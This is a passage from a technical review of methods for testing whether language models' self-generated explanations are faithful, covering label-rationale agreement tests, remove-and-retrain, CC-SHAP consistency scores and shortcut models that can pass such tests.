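| Most important for the explanation | Tests agreement | Checks the scores |

Wiegreffe and colleagues hide the tokens that score highest for the label and measure label accuracy to check whether the scores identify tokens that matter for the label. If these tokens were no more important than random ones, there would be no point in testing their effect on the explanation. The agreement test measures explanation quality after hiding the tokens that score highest for the label, and label accuracy after hiding those that score highest for the explanation.

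They also used the check to choose a scoring method. On CoS-E v1.0, hiding tokens chosen by the L1 norm lowered accuracy more than hiding those chosen by the signed sum. Multiplying each gradient by the embedding, another common method, did about as well as using the gradient alone, so they kept the simpler method.

Both kinds of score passed the check on all three datasets. The agreement results were also positive, though the paper shows them as curves without exact figures. Hiding the tokens most important to the explanation lowered label accuracy more than hiding random tokens did, but less than hiding the tokens most important to the label. Hiding the tokens most important to the label damaged explanation quality more than hiding random tokens did. Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that the joint model shows label-rationale association by this test too.

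Their rule for a pass is lenient. They defined agreement as a property that holds in both directions, but they count it as present in a given direction if at least one result is "notably different" from random, and they don't say how large a notable difference is. A model whose explanation words mattered for its labels, but whose label words did nothing for its explanations, would still have passed in one direction. Counting each direction separately made no difference here, since they report effects both ways on all three datasets. Parcalabescu and Frank's complaint about loosely defined similarity thresholds applies to this rule at least as well as to the noise test.

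### Explanation quality that recovers as more words are hidden

Lower label accuracy means more damage, but explanation quality is harder to interpret. As in the noise test, the rationale quality score falls to a minimum and then rises as more tokens are removed. Wiegreffe and colleagues again suspect that the observer has started to ignore the worst explanations.

They therefore use two criteria to decide whether hiding important tokens does more damage than hiding random ones. Before either curve has reached its turning point, the curve for important tokens should be lower. After both have passed it, the curve for important tokens should be higher, because the worse explanations have become, the more completely the observer ignores them. With invented scores, a pass could look like this:

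| Tokens hidden | Random tokens | Label's most important tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −6 | −6 |
| 10% | −8 | −11 |
| 20% | −12 | −15 |
| 30% | −9 | −5 |

At 10 per cent, −11 is below −8, so the first criterion holds. At 30 per cent, both curves have turned, and the second criterion holds because −5 is above −9. Someone who saw only the bottom row and didn't know about the turning point would conclude that hiding the important tokens did less harm.

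The criteria are reasonable if the suspicion about the observer is right. But the turning points have to be found on the same curves that the criteria are used to judge, with only three levels of hiding. Neither criterion covers a level at which only one of the curves has turned. The retrained models may also fail differently from the model in the noise test. Under heavy noise, that model writes gibberish, which an observer might well ignore, while a retrained model has learned to write explanations from inputs with gaps and may write fluent sentences supporting wrong answers. The paper prints sample outputs from the noise test but none from the retrained models, so readers can't tell which kind of bad explanation produced the upturn.

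### Why agreement could appear without a link

A deeper problem, also present in the noise test, is that the quality score tends to follow label accuracy. Hiding the label's tokens could therefore lower the score even if every explanation still fits its answer. The upturn suggests that the observer doesn't follow the explanations at every level, but before the upturn, this direction of the test may add little to the check on label accuracy.

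The opposite direction, from explanation tokens to label accuracy, avoids that problem. But it has another on CoS-E, where the answer choices are part of the input and the explanations often repeat the chosen answer. For example, the joint model's sentence about hamburgers begins "having fun". Hiding the input tokens that matter for writing that sentence would probably hide the answer choice "have fun", and the model is less likely to choose an answer it can't see. E-SNLI is a better case because its labels, such as "entailment", don't appear in the sentence pairs. The three datasets therefore don't provide equally strong evidence.

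Hiding random words is also a weak baseline. A random tenth of a question may be "a" or "while", and almost any task that requires reading the question depends more on "hamburger" than on "a". Two models, one trained only to label and the other only to explain, could easily rely on the same nouns and verbs.

Wiegreffe and colleagues had already trained one model that only predicts labels and another that only writes explanations for their comparison with pipelines, so they could have run a control. They could have hidden the tokens most important to the explanation model and retrained the label model. If its accuracy fell as far as in the original test, the agreement inside the joint model could be explained without an internal link. The published results don't rule this out.

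### Information in the text and use by the model

Retraining solves the problem of strange inputs by changing the model under study. The importance scores come from the original model, but the accuracy comes from a new one that has learned to predict without the hidden tokens. That accuracy measures how much useful information remains in the text.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that ROAR is still meaningful. If accuracy drops more than it does when inputs are hidden at random, they think the hidden inputs were very likely informative to the original model. If accuracy doesn't drop, either those inputs weren't necessary for the model or the remaining inputs contained the same information.

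The hamburger question shows how the second case could arise. Suppose the original model chooses "have fun" because nothing else is grammatical after "trying to". Correct scores would be high for "trying to". A new model trained with those words hidden could learn to choose the same answer from "friends", and accuracy would hardly change. The scores would then look wrong even though they described the original model accurately.

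Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, propose a way around this. They hide some tokens, retrain the model, and use scores from the retrained model to choose which tokens to hide next. Their example is the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." Once "great" is hidden, the retrained model has to rely on "liked", so "liked" gets a high score and is hidden next. On an artificial problem in which four of 16 features carried the same information, this recursive version ranked the features correctly and ordinary ROAR didn't. On a dataset of long medical records about diabetes, only the recursive version showed that gradient scores were better than random. Wiegreffe and colleagues used the ordinary version, which could have made them miss an effect, but they found effects throughout, so redundancy doesn't threaten their positive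 result.

A positive result can also mislead. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives a small proof. An input has two independent features, each 0 or 1, and the correct label always equals the first feature. If an explanation method reports that a model treats the second feature as important, ROAR hides that feature. A retrained model can still predict the label from the first, so the method gets a bad score. A rule that always hides the first feature, whatever the model does, gets a perfect score because no retrained model can then do better than guessing, even though the rule contains no information about any model.

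They found the same thing with real images. Blurring a map of importance scores can't add information about the model that produced it, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring tends to join scattered pixels into patches, and hiding a patch destroys more of a picture than hiding the same number of scattered pixels. Song and colleagues warn that the bias may look different in text, which has no close equivalent of a blurry patch. But the proof doesn't depend on images. On CoS-E, a rule that always hid words from the answer choices would probably do more damage than random hiding, even though it uses no information about the model.

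An error in the opposite direction comes from the pattern of gaps. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a classifier that says whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. Good scores will lead the tester to hide the object, and the new model can then give the right answer by looking at where the gap is. They express this as an identity:

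I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

I stands for mutual information, which is how much one thing reveals about another, and a bar means "given that we already know". C is the correct class, M is the pattern of hidden positions, and x′ is the input after hiding. The left side determines how accurate a retrained model can be. The first term on the right is the class information left in the visible features, which is what the tester wants to know. The second is the class information in the pattern of hidden positions. The third can cancel the second, but it is zero if x′ plainly shows which positions are hidden.

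T5's mask tokens are visible to the model. If their positions reveal part of the answer, a retrained model does better than it should, and hiding important tokens appears less harmful. Randomly placed masks provide no such clue, so the comparison is biased against finding an effect on labels. This bias might cause a false failure, but it can't explain the pass in 2021.

### Inputs outside the training distribution

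The alternative to retraining is to keep the original model and accept that its inputs will be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data it was trained on. Hooker and colleagues objected that one can't then tell whether a fall in accuracy comes from lost information or from the inputs being out-of-distribution.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider that objection incomplete. They argue that for one particular trained model, the cause of a drop in confidence is clear, since it fell because words were replaced. They worry instead about where the model's response to the replacement comes from. Suppose a model is trained to classify single words as positive or negative, and a tester measures a word's importance by replacing it with a mask token. That token did not appear in the training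 data for that task, so the model's response depends largely on its random starting values and other training choices. The importance score would then partly reflect chance, although people expect it to reflect what the model learned from data.

They address this by training the model on such inputs. Each training batch includes a second copy of every example, with the same label, in which only 5 to 50 per cent of the tokens remain. They choose these tokens at random, so they don't need to calculate importance scores during training. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six text datasets. It also made models up to 22.9 points more robust to missing tokens on SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs that E-SNLI builds on.

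This training also changed how good the importance scores appeared. One common measure is comprehensiveness, which is how much a model's confidence drops when the supposedly important tokens are removed. For scores found by random search, comprehensiveness was up to 24 points lower in models trained this way than in ordinary ones. Hase and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores looked good on ordinary models partly because those models respond erratically to strange inputs.

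For feature-importance agreement, this approach would have a clear advantage over ROAR because one could train the joint T5 model once with random tokens hidden, then hide the tokens important to the label and measure that same model's explanations. It would also give results for individual questions, while ROAR can only judge the scores for a whole dataset at once. However, it requires control over training, so it can't test an already trained model without retraining it.

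Researchers have proposed other remedies that leave the original model alone:

- Eval-X, which *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes as a variant of ROAR, uses one separate evaluation model trained on inputs with random parts hidden. Hase and colleagues object that this model may not behave like the one that needs explaining.
- Rong and colleagues fill gaps in images with noisy estimates based on the surrounding pixels. This makes the gaps harder to spot and removes the need to retrain, though neighboring words are a much poorer guide to a missing word than neighboring pixels are to a missing pixel.
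- Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, delete part of each token's embedding in proportion to its score, so that no word vanishes completely. With this change, comprehensiveness preferred real importance scores to random ones in 53 per cent of cases, up from 39 per cent.

That last result is an improvement, but a measure that ranks real scores above random ones about half the time doesn't help much in judging any single explanation.

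If a tester must hide words from an ordinary model, the method matters. Hase and colleagues compared five methods. Replacing the words with mask tokens or making the model's attention mechanism skip them disturbed the models least. Deleting the words or setting their embeddings to zero was often worse, in one case by more than ten points of accuracy.

### How far to trust the gradients

The agreement test relies on gradient scores, and evidence that these scores are faithful is mixed. In image experiments, Hooker and colleagues found that hiding the pixels that plain gradients ranked most important hurt the model's performance less than hiding random pixels. Wiegreffe and colleagues found the opposite for T5. Madsen and colleagues compared four kinds of score on eight text datasets with two types of model. No kind was consistently best, and faithfulness depended on both the model and the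 task. They also found that integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one, was rarely worth about 50 times the computation.

Hase and colleagues report that plain gradients did much worse than the other methods they tried. But they summed the signed gradient values for each token, an approach Wiegreffe and colleagues had rejected in favor of the L1 norm. Conclusions about gradient attribution in general may therefore depend on how researchers reduce each token's gradient to a single number.

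Different methods also disagree about the same model. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) compared how several methods rank input tokens, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. For DistilBERT, a small transformer, on SNLI, τ was only 0.15 between integrated gradients and LIME, a method based on hiding random words. Closely related methods agreed more, with τ up to 0.56. The paper did not test plain gradients. Disagreement doesn't show which method is wrong, but it does mean that a researcher could get quite different "important words" by choosing a different method.

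The appendix of the 2021 paper contains similar evidence. The gradient alone and the gradient multiplied by the embedding performed about equally well in the ROAR check on CoS-E v1.0. But on average they shared 17 per cent of the tokens in their top 10 per cent, 24 per cent in their top 20 and 31 per cent in their top 30. Two random selections would share about 10, 20 and 30 per cent. So two methods that chose largely different words looked about equally reliable, and the check can't determine which words the original model used.

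Larger models make such checks harder to repeat. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, still calls ROAR one of the more defensible ways to test importance scores, but says the compute needed for retraining has kept it to small scales. A safeguard that takes less compute is to run the agreement test with several scoring methods. If the result holds for plain gradients but disappears when each gradient is multiplied by its embedding, it reflects the choice of scores more than the model's explanations.

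## CC-SHAP: measuring the same agreement in larger language models

The 2021 test relies on retraining, which would be impractical for a model with 40 billion parameters. Parcalabescu and Frank proposed CC-SHAP, a consistency measure with a similar rationale that leaves the model unchanged. It uses Shapley values to compare how much each input token contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation, and it produces a separate score for every explanation.

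### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the input tokens, and the payout is the probability that the model assigns to an output token. To find one input token's contribution, a tester hides different sets of the other input tokens and records how much the probability changes when that token is revealed.

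The result depends on which other words the model can already see. Suppose an invented model gives the answer "have fun" these probabilities:

| Visible words | Probability of "have fun" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2 |
| "friends" | 0.5 |
| "trying to" | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.8 |

The word "friends" adds 0.3 to the probability on its own and 0.2 when "trying to" is already visible, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. For "trying to", the two increases are 0.4 and 0.3, so its value is 0.35. Shapley values and the starting probability always add up to the probability with everything visible, which here is 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.35 = 0.8.

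For N input tokens, the Shapley value of token j is

φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ val(S ∪ {j}) − val(S) ]

S runs through every set of tokens that doesn't contain j, |S| is the number of tokens in it, and val(S) is the probability when the model sees only those tokens. The second bracket is what j adds to S. The first is a weight, equal to the share of all possible orderings of the tokens in which exactly the tokens in S come before j. (The formula printed in the paper lacks a factor of 1/N, but this cancels out in the next step.)

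The number of sets doubles with each extra token. A question of 14 tokens, about the average for CoS-E v1.0, has 16,384 sets. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore sample 2p + 1 sets at random, where p is the number of tokens they hide and reveal. For 14 tokens that means 29 sets, so the values are fairly rough estimates.

### From contributions to a single score

The rest of the calculation turns these values into two lists, one for the answer and one for the explanation:

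1. Estimate the Shapley value of every token in the question, separately for each token that the model writes.
2. Divide each value by the sum of their sizes, rⱼ = φⱼ / Σᵢ|φᵢ|. The resulting contribution ratios lie between −1 and 1 and keep their signs. A negative ratio means that the input token made the output token less likely.
3. Average the ratios over all T tokens of the output, cⱼ = Σₜ rⱼᵗ / T. Do this once for the answer and once for the explanation.
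4. Compare the two lists by their cosine distance, which depends on the angle between them and ignores their overall size. CC-SHAP is 1 minus this distance.

The score is 1 if the two lists are proportional and −1 if they are exact opposites. Averaging keeps a long explanation from outweighing a short answer, which could happen with the summed gradient scores of 2021. But every word of the explanation counts equally, so "the" has as much weight as "friends". If the question had almost no influence on an output token, the division could also produce large ratios for that token, so Parcalabescu and Frank added a check for these rare cases.

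When a model explains an answer it has already given, its input also includes that answer and a prompt such as "Why did you choose (B)?" CC-SHAP leaves this extra text out of the comparison, since the model didn't have it when it answered. A model could therefore base its explanation almost entirely on the answer and still score well, if the parts of the question influenced the explanation in about the same proportions as they influenced the answer.

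### A worked example

Take a question with three tokens, whose contributions to the answer are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). If the contributions to the explanation are (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), the score is

(0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6) / (√0.46 × √0.46) = 0.21 / 0.46 ≈ 0.46

The numerator multiplies the lists token by token and sums the products, and the denominator corrects for the lists' magnitudes. If the contributions to the explanation are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) instead, the score is 0.43 / (√0.46 × √0.42), or about 0.98.

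The second result is unsurprising, because the tokens have the same order of importance in both lists. In the first case the order is completely reversed, but the score is still well above 0. Two lists of positive numbers can never have a negative cosine, so a negative score requires some tokens to have opposite signs in the two lists. If the explanation's list is (−0.6, 0.3, 0.1), for example, the score falls to about −0.57.

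### How it differs from the 2021 test

CC-SHAP measures the model that wrote the explanation, whereas the 2021 test had to measure retrained copies. It doesn't use correct answers or the rationale quality score, so a model that wrongly answers "indigestion" can still get a high score if its explanation relies on the same input words as its answer. It also works for a chain of thought, where the model writes out its reasoning before the final answer.

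Because CC-SHAP does not retrain the model, the model may never have trained on inputs with gaps. SHAP, the method that estimates the Shapley values, creates such inputs by hiding random parts of the original, so Hase and colleagues' objection to them applies here too. CC-SHAP also has no equivalent of the 2021 check against random words and relies instead on the mathematical properties of Shapley values.

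It also does not set a passing score. The paper's tables highlight scores of 0.10 or more as high, far below the 0.46 of the reversed example.

### Scores on the models of 2023

Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 open models. Ten are base and chat versions of LLaMA 2, Mistral and Falcon, where the chat version has had extra training to follow instructions. The other is GPT-2, which is older and much weaker. There were 100 examples from each of five tasks:

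- E-SNLI.
- ComVE, where the model picks the sentence that goes against common sense, such as one that puts lobsters in the mountains.
- Three tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. They cover ambiguous pronouns, judgements about causes, and the order of five objects.

These are the average scores for explanations that the models wrote after answering:

| Model | E-SNLI | ComVE | Pronouns | Causes | Five objects |
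|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | −0.11 | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.14 | −0.11 |
| LLaMA 2 7B chat | 0.13 | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.27 | −0.10 |
| LLaMA 2 13B chat | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.08 | −0.09 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.08 |
| Mistral 7B chat | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.07 | 0.02 | −0.09 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
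| Falcon 7B chat | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Falcon 40B chat | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| GPT-2 | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.06 | 0.00 |

The chat version scores higher than its base version in 22 of the 25 comparisons, and all three exceptions involve Falcon 40B. For chains of thought, the chat version scores higher in only 17 of 25. The highest average in either setting is 0.35, for GPT-2's chains of thought on ComVE. GPT-2 was apparently guessing on those questions, since it got 49 per cent of them right with two choices each.

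All of these averages are below the 0.46 of the reversed example, probably in part because some tokens have negative contributions. Sampling may also lower them, because random errors in two lists tend to pull their cosine towards 0. It's therefore hard to tell how much of the gap between these averages and 1 comes from the models and how much from errors in the estimates.

Parcalabescu and Frank found no clear trend with model size, but they don't rule one out. The only 13-billion-parameter models they tested were LLaMA 2 and the only 40-billion ones were Falcon, so any effect of size would be hard to separate from differences between model families.

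The individual contributions can also show where an explanation departs from an answer. Parcalabescu and Frank inserted the word "outside" into a CoS-E question about reading and compared the contributions with those for the original question. In four of the five models, the contributions to the answer stayed much the same while those to the explanation changed. In the fifth, GPT-2, neither changed much. This is a single question, but a test that only checks whether the answer changed would have missed the change in the contributions to the explanation.

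### Cost and repeated runs

CC-SHAP takes around four minutes per example. It could score about 4,000 explanations in the 270 hours that retraining nine E-SNLI models would take, though the hardware and models aren't comparable. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) left it out of the model-size experiments in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* because it was too slow. In their main experiments, it ranked the more faithful of two explanations higher between 32 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the task and model, where chance is 50 per cent.

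To see how much the results vary, Parcalabescu and Frank ran seven of the models three times on the 100 ComVE examples. The CC-SHAP averages barely changed between runs, while the results of the other tests varied considerably. They explain that a model may word its explanation differently in each run while the input contributions remain almost the same.

That stability is reassuring for averages over 100 examples, but less so for the score of a single explanation, where errors don't average out. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models' explanations of themselves, argues that evaluations should account for this kind of randomness and not treat one run as definitive evidence.

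### Much higher scores on newer models

Parcalabescu and Frank later applied CC-SHAP to three models that process images as well as text. These models were less self-consistent than the text-only models because the image contributed more to the explanation than to the answer.

Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, used it on two newer families of text models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. They wanted to know whether quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, makes explanations less faithful. Before quantization, the scores were:

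| Model | E-SNLI | HealthFC (health claims) | ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.843 | 0.772 | 0.039 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.819 | 0.804 | 0.170 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.835 | 0.808 | 0.553 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.876 | 0.826 | 0.797 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.742 | 0.745 | 0.946 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.741 | 0.409 | 0.895 |

On E-SNLI, the lowest of these scores is four times the best score of 2023. Any of several differences between the two studies could have contributed to this gap, so it doesn't show that models have become far more self-consistent. The studies have no model in common and used different prompts. Wang and colleagues also had the models always choose the most likely next token, while the earlier study sampled from the possible ones.

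Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to give more faithful explanations. Their CC-SHAP scores support this for Qwen2.5, mostly because of the steep rise on ECQA. The Llama 3 scores are evidence against it, since the 70B model scores no higher than the 8B model on any of the three datasets and much lower on HealthFC.

Quantization lowered CC-SHAP by only 0.05 on average, but some drops were much larger. With one 4-bit method, Llama 3 70B's score fell from 0.741 to 0.278 on E-SNLI. Wang and colleagues advise people who use a quantized model to check its explanations on their own task.

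### Cheaper versions and what they show about the score

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, considered 100 examples per task too few to support firm conclusions. They built a collection of more than 85,000 answers with 428,000 explanations, using two small Llama models and four sets of multiple-choice questions. At four minutes per explanation, CC-SHAP would have needed over three years of continuous computing, so they replaced the Shapley values with two faster attribution methods, LIME and a version of integrated gradients.

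They also tried a different way of comparing the lists. Spearman's rank correlation looks only at the order of the tokens, from most to least important. It is −1 for the reversed example above and 1 for the other one, where the cosine gave 0.46 and 0.98. For Llama 3.1 8B on ECQA, with five explanations of each answer, the average scores were:

| Attribution | Comparison | Worst of five | Mean | Best of five |
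|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Cosine | 0.077 | 0.082 | 0.087 |
| LIME | Rank correlation | 0.051 | 0.185 | 0.318 |
| Integrated gradients | Cosine | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| Integrated gradients | Rank correlation | 0.338 | 0.417 | 0.491 |

Cosine similarity is nearly the same for the best explanation as for the worst. Admoni and colleagues prefer rank correlation because it separates them more clearly. In one example, a model's answer is that a boat with sails needs windy weather. The explanation that wind fills the sails has a rank correlation of 0.25, while the one that is about calm seas has 0.08. Still, a noisy measure would also spread the scores out, so a wide spread alone doesn't prove that rank correlation identifies the better explanations.

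These results suggest a possible explanation for CC-SHAP's stability. CC-SHAP also uses the cosine, and if the cosine hardly changes from one explanation to the next, repeated runs will agree even if the explanations differ in quality. However, Admoni and colleagues didn't use Shapley values for this comparison, so CC-SHAP may be more sensitive than the versions they tested.

Average CC-SHAP scores for correct and incorrect answers differed by about 0.01 at most, in no consistent direction. Measures that compare contributions therefore seem to avoid the rationale quality score's dependence on accuracy, which is a clear advantage.

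The choice of attribution method is a more serious problem. Admoni and colleagues ranked five explanations of each answer by self-consistency, once using LIME and once using integrated gradients. The two methods agreed on the best explanation about 20 per cent of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60 per cent. Two random rankings would be expected to agree just as much, although Admoni and colleagues describe the agreement as moderate. On these figures, knowing which explanation is most self-consistent under LIME doesn't help predict which is most self-consistent under integrated gradients.

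The same problem appeared when Admoni and colleagues tried to improve the scores by training. They trained a model on pairs of its own explanations to prefer the one with the higher rank correlation. With LIME, the mean for Llama 3.1 8B on ECQA rose from 0.18 to 0.21, with little change in accuracy. Training on the best explanations alone, without the worst for contrast, lowered the mean to 0.11. The gains carried over to other sets of questions, but mostly not to other attribution methods. Admoni and colleagues don't think the model had learned to exploit quirks of LIME, because the cosine also improved. But the cosine was calculated from the same LIME scores, so its improvement can't rule this out.

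### Self-consistency and the inside of the model

Wang and colleagues report CC-SHAP as a measure of faithfulness, but Parcalabescu and Frank say it measures self-consistency, meaning agreement among a model's own outputs or among the influences of the input on them. They consider similar contributions a necessary condition for a faithful explanation. The condition is not sufficient, because the same words could matter to an answer and to its explanation even if different parts of the model produced the two.

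The CC-SHAP paper compares tests of a model's outputs to a police officer who questions a suspect for hours, waiting for a contradiction. A test of the model's inner workings would be more like a lie detector, which picks up signals that are hard to suppress. CC-SHAP is only a small step toward such a test, because it traces the influence of the input on the output without examining the computation in between. *NeuroFaith* (2025) goes further by comparing explanations with an analysis of the model's internal representations, on classification tasks and on questions that require two linked steps of reasoning.

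## Why passing these tests does not establish faithfulness

The 2021 results don't establish that the T5 models' explanations are faithful, and Wiegreffe and colleagues don't claim that they do. A faithful explanation requires a link inside the model between label and explanation, and the T5 models showed signs of such a link. But concluding from this that their explanations are faithful is like concluding that someone with a fever must have measles because measles causes fever.

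A model's labels and explanations could fail together, or depend on the same words, without any link between them. Even if they are linked, the explanation could still give the wrong reason for the label.

A pass may still be some evidence of faithfulness, but how much depends on how often unfaithful models pass. Suppose half of all self-explaining models are faithful and 95 per cent of those pass a test. If only 20 per cent of the unfaithful models pass, a pass raises the probability that a model is faithful from 50 to 83 per cent. If 80 per cent pass, it rises to just 54 per cent. Nobody knows how often unfaithful models pass the 2021 tests. All three joint models passed, and Wiegreffe and colleagues didn't include a model they knew to be unfaithful. But there are several reasons to expect that many unfaithful models would pass.

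### Outputs that fail together without a link

In the noise test, damaged information passes through T5's encoder to its decoder, which generates both the label and the explanation. Both can therefore get worse together even if neither influences the other.

The published outputs look like a general breakdown of the model. At a noise variance of 25, the output for the question about air conditioning is mostly the word "explain" repeated, and the output for the question about the granddaughter is "answer:" repeated. A model in this state can't write anything sensible, so it isn't surprising that its label and its explanation fail at about the same noise level.

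A simple control would add the same noise to two separate models, one trained only to label and the other only to explain. Both would start from T5-Base with the same embeddings, so they might well break down at similar noise levels. If they did, the matching breakdown in the joint model would not be evidence of an internal link between its labels and explanations.

The joint model writes its label before its explanation, so noise that changes the label from "house" to "movie theatre" should also lead the explanation to defend the new label. The explanation then depends on the finished answer, but not necessarily on whatever led to that answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) distinguishes an explanation that reuses the computation behind an answer from one that reconstructs a story from the answer alone, and either kind could pass the noise test.

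This order also affects the feature-importance test, though not its gradient scores. Those scores treat the label as fixed once the model has written it, so they leave out any influence an input word has on the explanation through the label. But the retrained models write their own labels, so hiding a word that mattered only to the label could make it seem important to the explanation too.

In an experiment with newer models, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* kept a model's answer the same but replaced its explanation with one from a different family of models. Other models then used either the original explanation or the replacement to predict how the first model would behave. If explanations were only stories reconstructed from a question and its answer, the replacements should have worked about as well as the originals. In all five model families, the model's own explanations led to significantly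 better predictions.

This is good evidence that a model's explanations contain information about the model that its answer doesn't, but weaker evidence that they give the real reasons for that answer. For example, a model might reveal a mistaken belief about sailing in an explanation and act on it in later answers, even if the belief didn't influence the answer it was explaining.

The way E-SNLI was collected also gives a simple reason for labels and explanations to depend on the same words. Camburu and colleagues required workers to use at least half of their highlighted words in the explanation, spelled the same way. For contradictions, workers had to highlight at least one word in each sentence, and for neutral pairs they could highlight words only in the hypothesis. The training explanations are therefore full of words that people considered essential to the label, and most models would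 need those words both to predict the label and to generate the explanation.

### A shortcut that passes both tests

The SNLI sentence pairs have a weakness that shows how an unfaithful model could pass these tests. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. It labelled 67 per cent of the pairs correctly, compared with 34.3 per cent for always choosing the most common label.

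The classifier could do this because the crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in predictable ways. When they needed a contradiction, they often added a negation. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the contradicting hypothesis is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Words such as "nobody" and "never" are strong signs of contradiction, and so is "sleeping", which conflicts with almost any activity.

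More capable models seem to use these clues too. Gururangan and colleagues tested three leading systems of the time, which scored 92 to 93 per cent on the pairs the simple classifier got right but only 69 to 73 per cent on the rest.

Camburu and colleagues concluded that these shortcuts work much better for labels than for explanations. They trained two networks on the hypothesis alone, one to predict the label and the other to write the explanation. On 100 test examples, the first got 66 labels right, while the second earned a total of only 6.83 points for its explanations, with partial credit. Their conclusion seems right, but it also means that a model can choose a label by shortcut and still need the premise to write a good explanation, which gives it a reason to use different information for the two tasks.

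Here is an invented example:

- **Premise:** A man is sleeping on a park bench.
- **Hypothesis:** The man is not resting.
- **Label:** contradiction
- **Explanation:** Sleeping is a way of resting, so it is wrong to say that the man is not resting.

Suppose the model answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "not". The label is correct, and the explanation that sleeping is a way of resting is sound, but the model did not use that fact to choose the label.

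Under a little noise, the model can still recognise "not", so the label stays the same. It can also recognise "sleeping" and "resting", so the explanation remains sound. Under heavy noise, it can't recognise any of the three words, and both outputs fail. At some level in between, it might recognise "not" but miss "sleeping", which would count as a failure for this pair. But the 2021 test compares averages over a dataset, and these could still fall together.

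The model could also pass the feature-importance test, because both the label and the explanation depend on "not". With "not" hidden, the hypothesis becomes "The man is … resting", and a retrained model would probably answer "entailment" and explain that sleeping is a way of resting. This would mislead the observer, who sees the full question, and so lower the quality score. The test in the other direction hides the words that matter to the explanation, which here are "sleeping", "resting" and "not", and measures the effect on the label. Hiding 30 per cent of the pair's 13 words would remove about four, enough to include all three, and label accuracy would fall because "not" was gone. A model with enough shortcuts like this one could show agreement in both directions across the dataset.

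CC-SHAP doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose "sleeping", "not" and "resting" contribute 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 to the label, and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to the explanation. The score is

(0.1 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.3) / (√0.66 × √0.34) ≈ 0.80

That is more than twice the highest average in the 2023 experiments. The score shows that both outputs depend heavily on "not", but it can't show whether the word triggers the label or has a role in an argument.

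Changing the hypothesis to "The man is not awake" would expose this shortcut. The correct label becomes "entailment", and anyone who believed the earlier explanation would expect the model to get this right by comparing sleeping with being awake. The shortcut model would still answer "contradiction". Adding random noise or hiding words would not produce this hypothesis.

Learning to explain its answers doesn't reliably stop a model from using shortcuts. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Ross, 2022) tested models of six sizes on questions where common shortcuts lead to wrong answers. Training on human explanations sometimes reduced the models' reliance on shortcuts when there was little training data, but tended to increase it when there was more. We therefore can't assume that a model with good explanations has learned to choose its labels for good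 reasons.

### Separate pathways and shared parameters

Parcalabescu and Frank argue more generally that consistent outputs may come from two separate internal pathways. These pathways might not even share parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

Finding shared parameters wouldn't show that an explanation is faithful, since a model could use the same parameters to produce an answer and an explanation that contradict each other. In the joint T5 model, one encoder and one decoder handle both outputs, so some sharing is certain whatever a test shows. The shortcut model could have this design too. It would use many of the same parameters for the label and the explanation, but it would use "not" as a trigger for the label and as part of an argument in the explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank add that even if we could see inside a model, nobody has decided how much the two pathways must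 differ for an explanation to count as unfaithful.

They also regard any pass as temporary, because a model may seem consistent only until someone finds the right edit to the input. Their example is again natural language inference, the task in SNLI. Researchers took some time to notice that models trained on this task could answer correctly without seeing the premise, because the problem did not show until someone removed the premise from the input.

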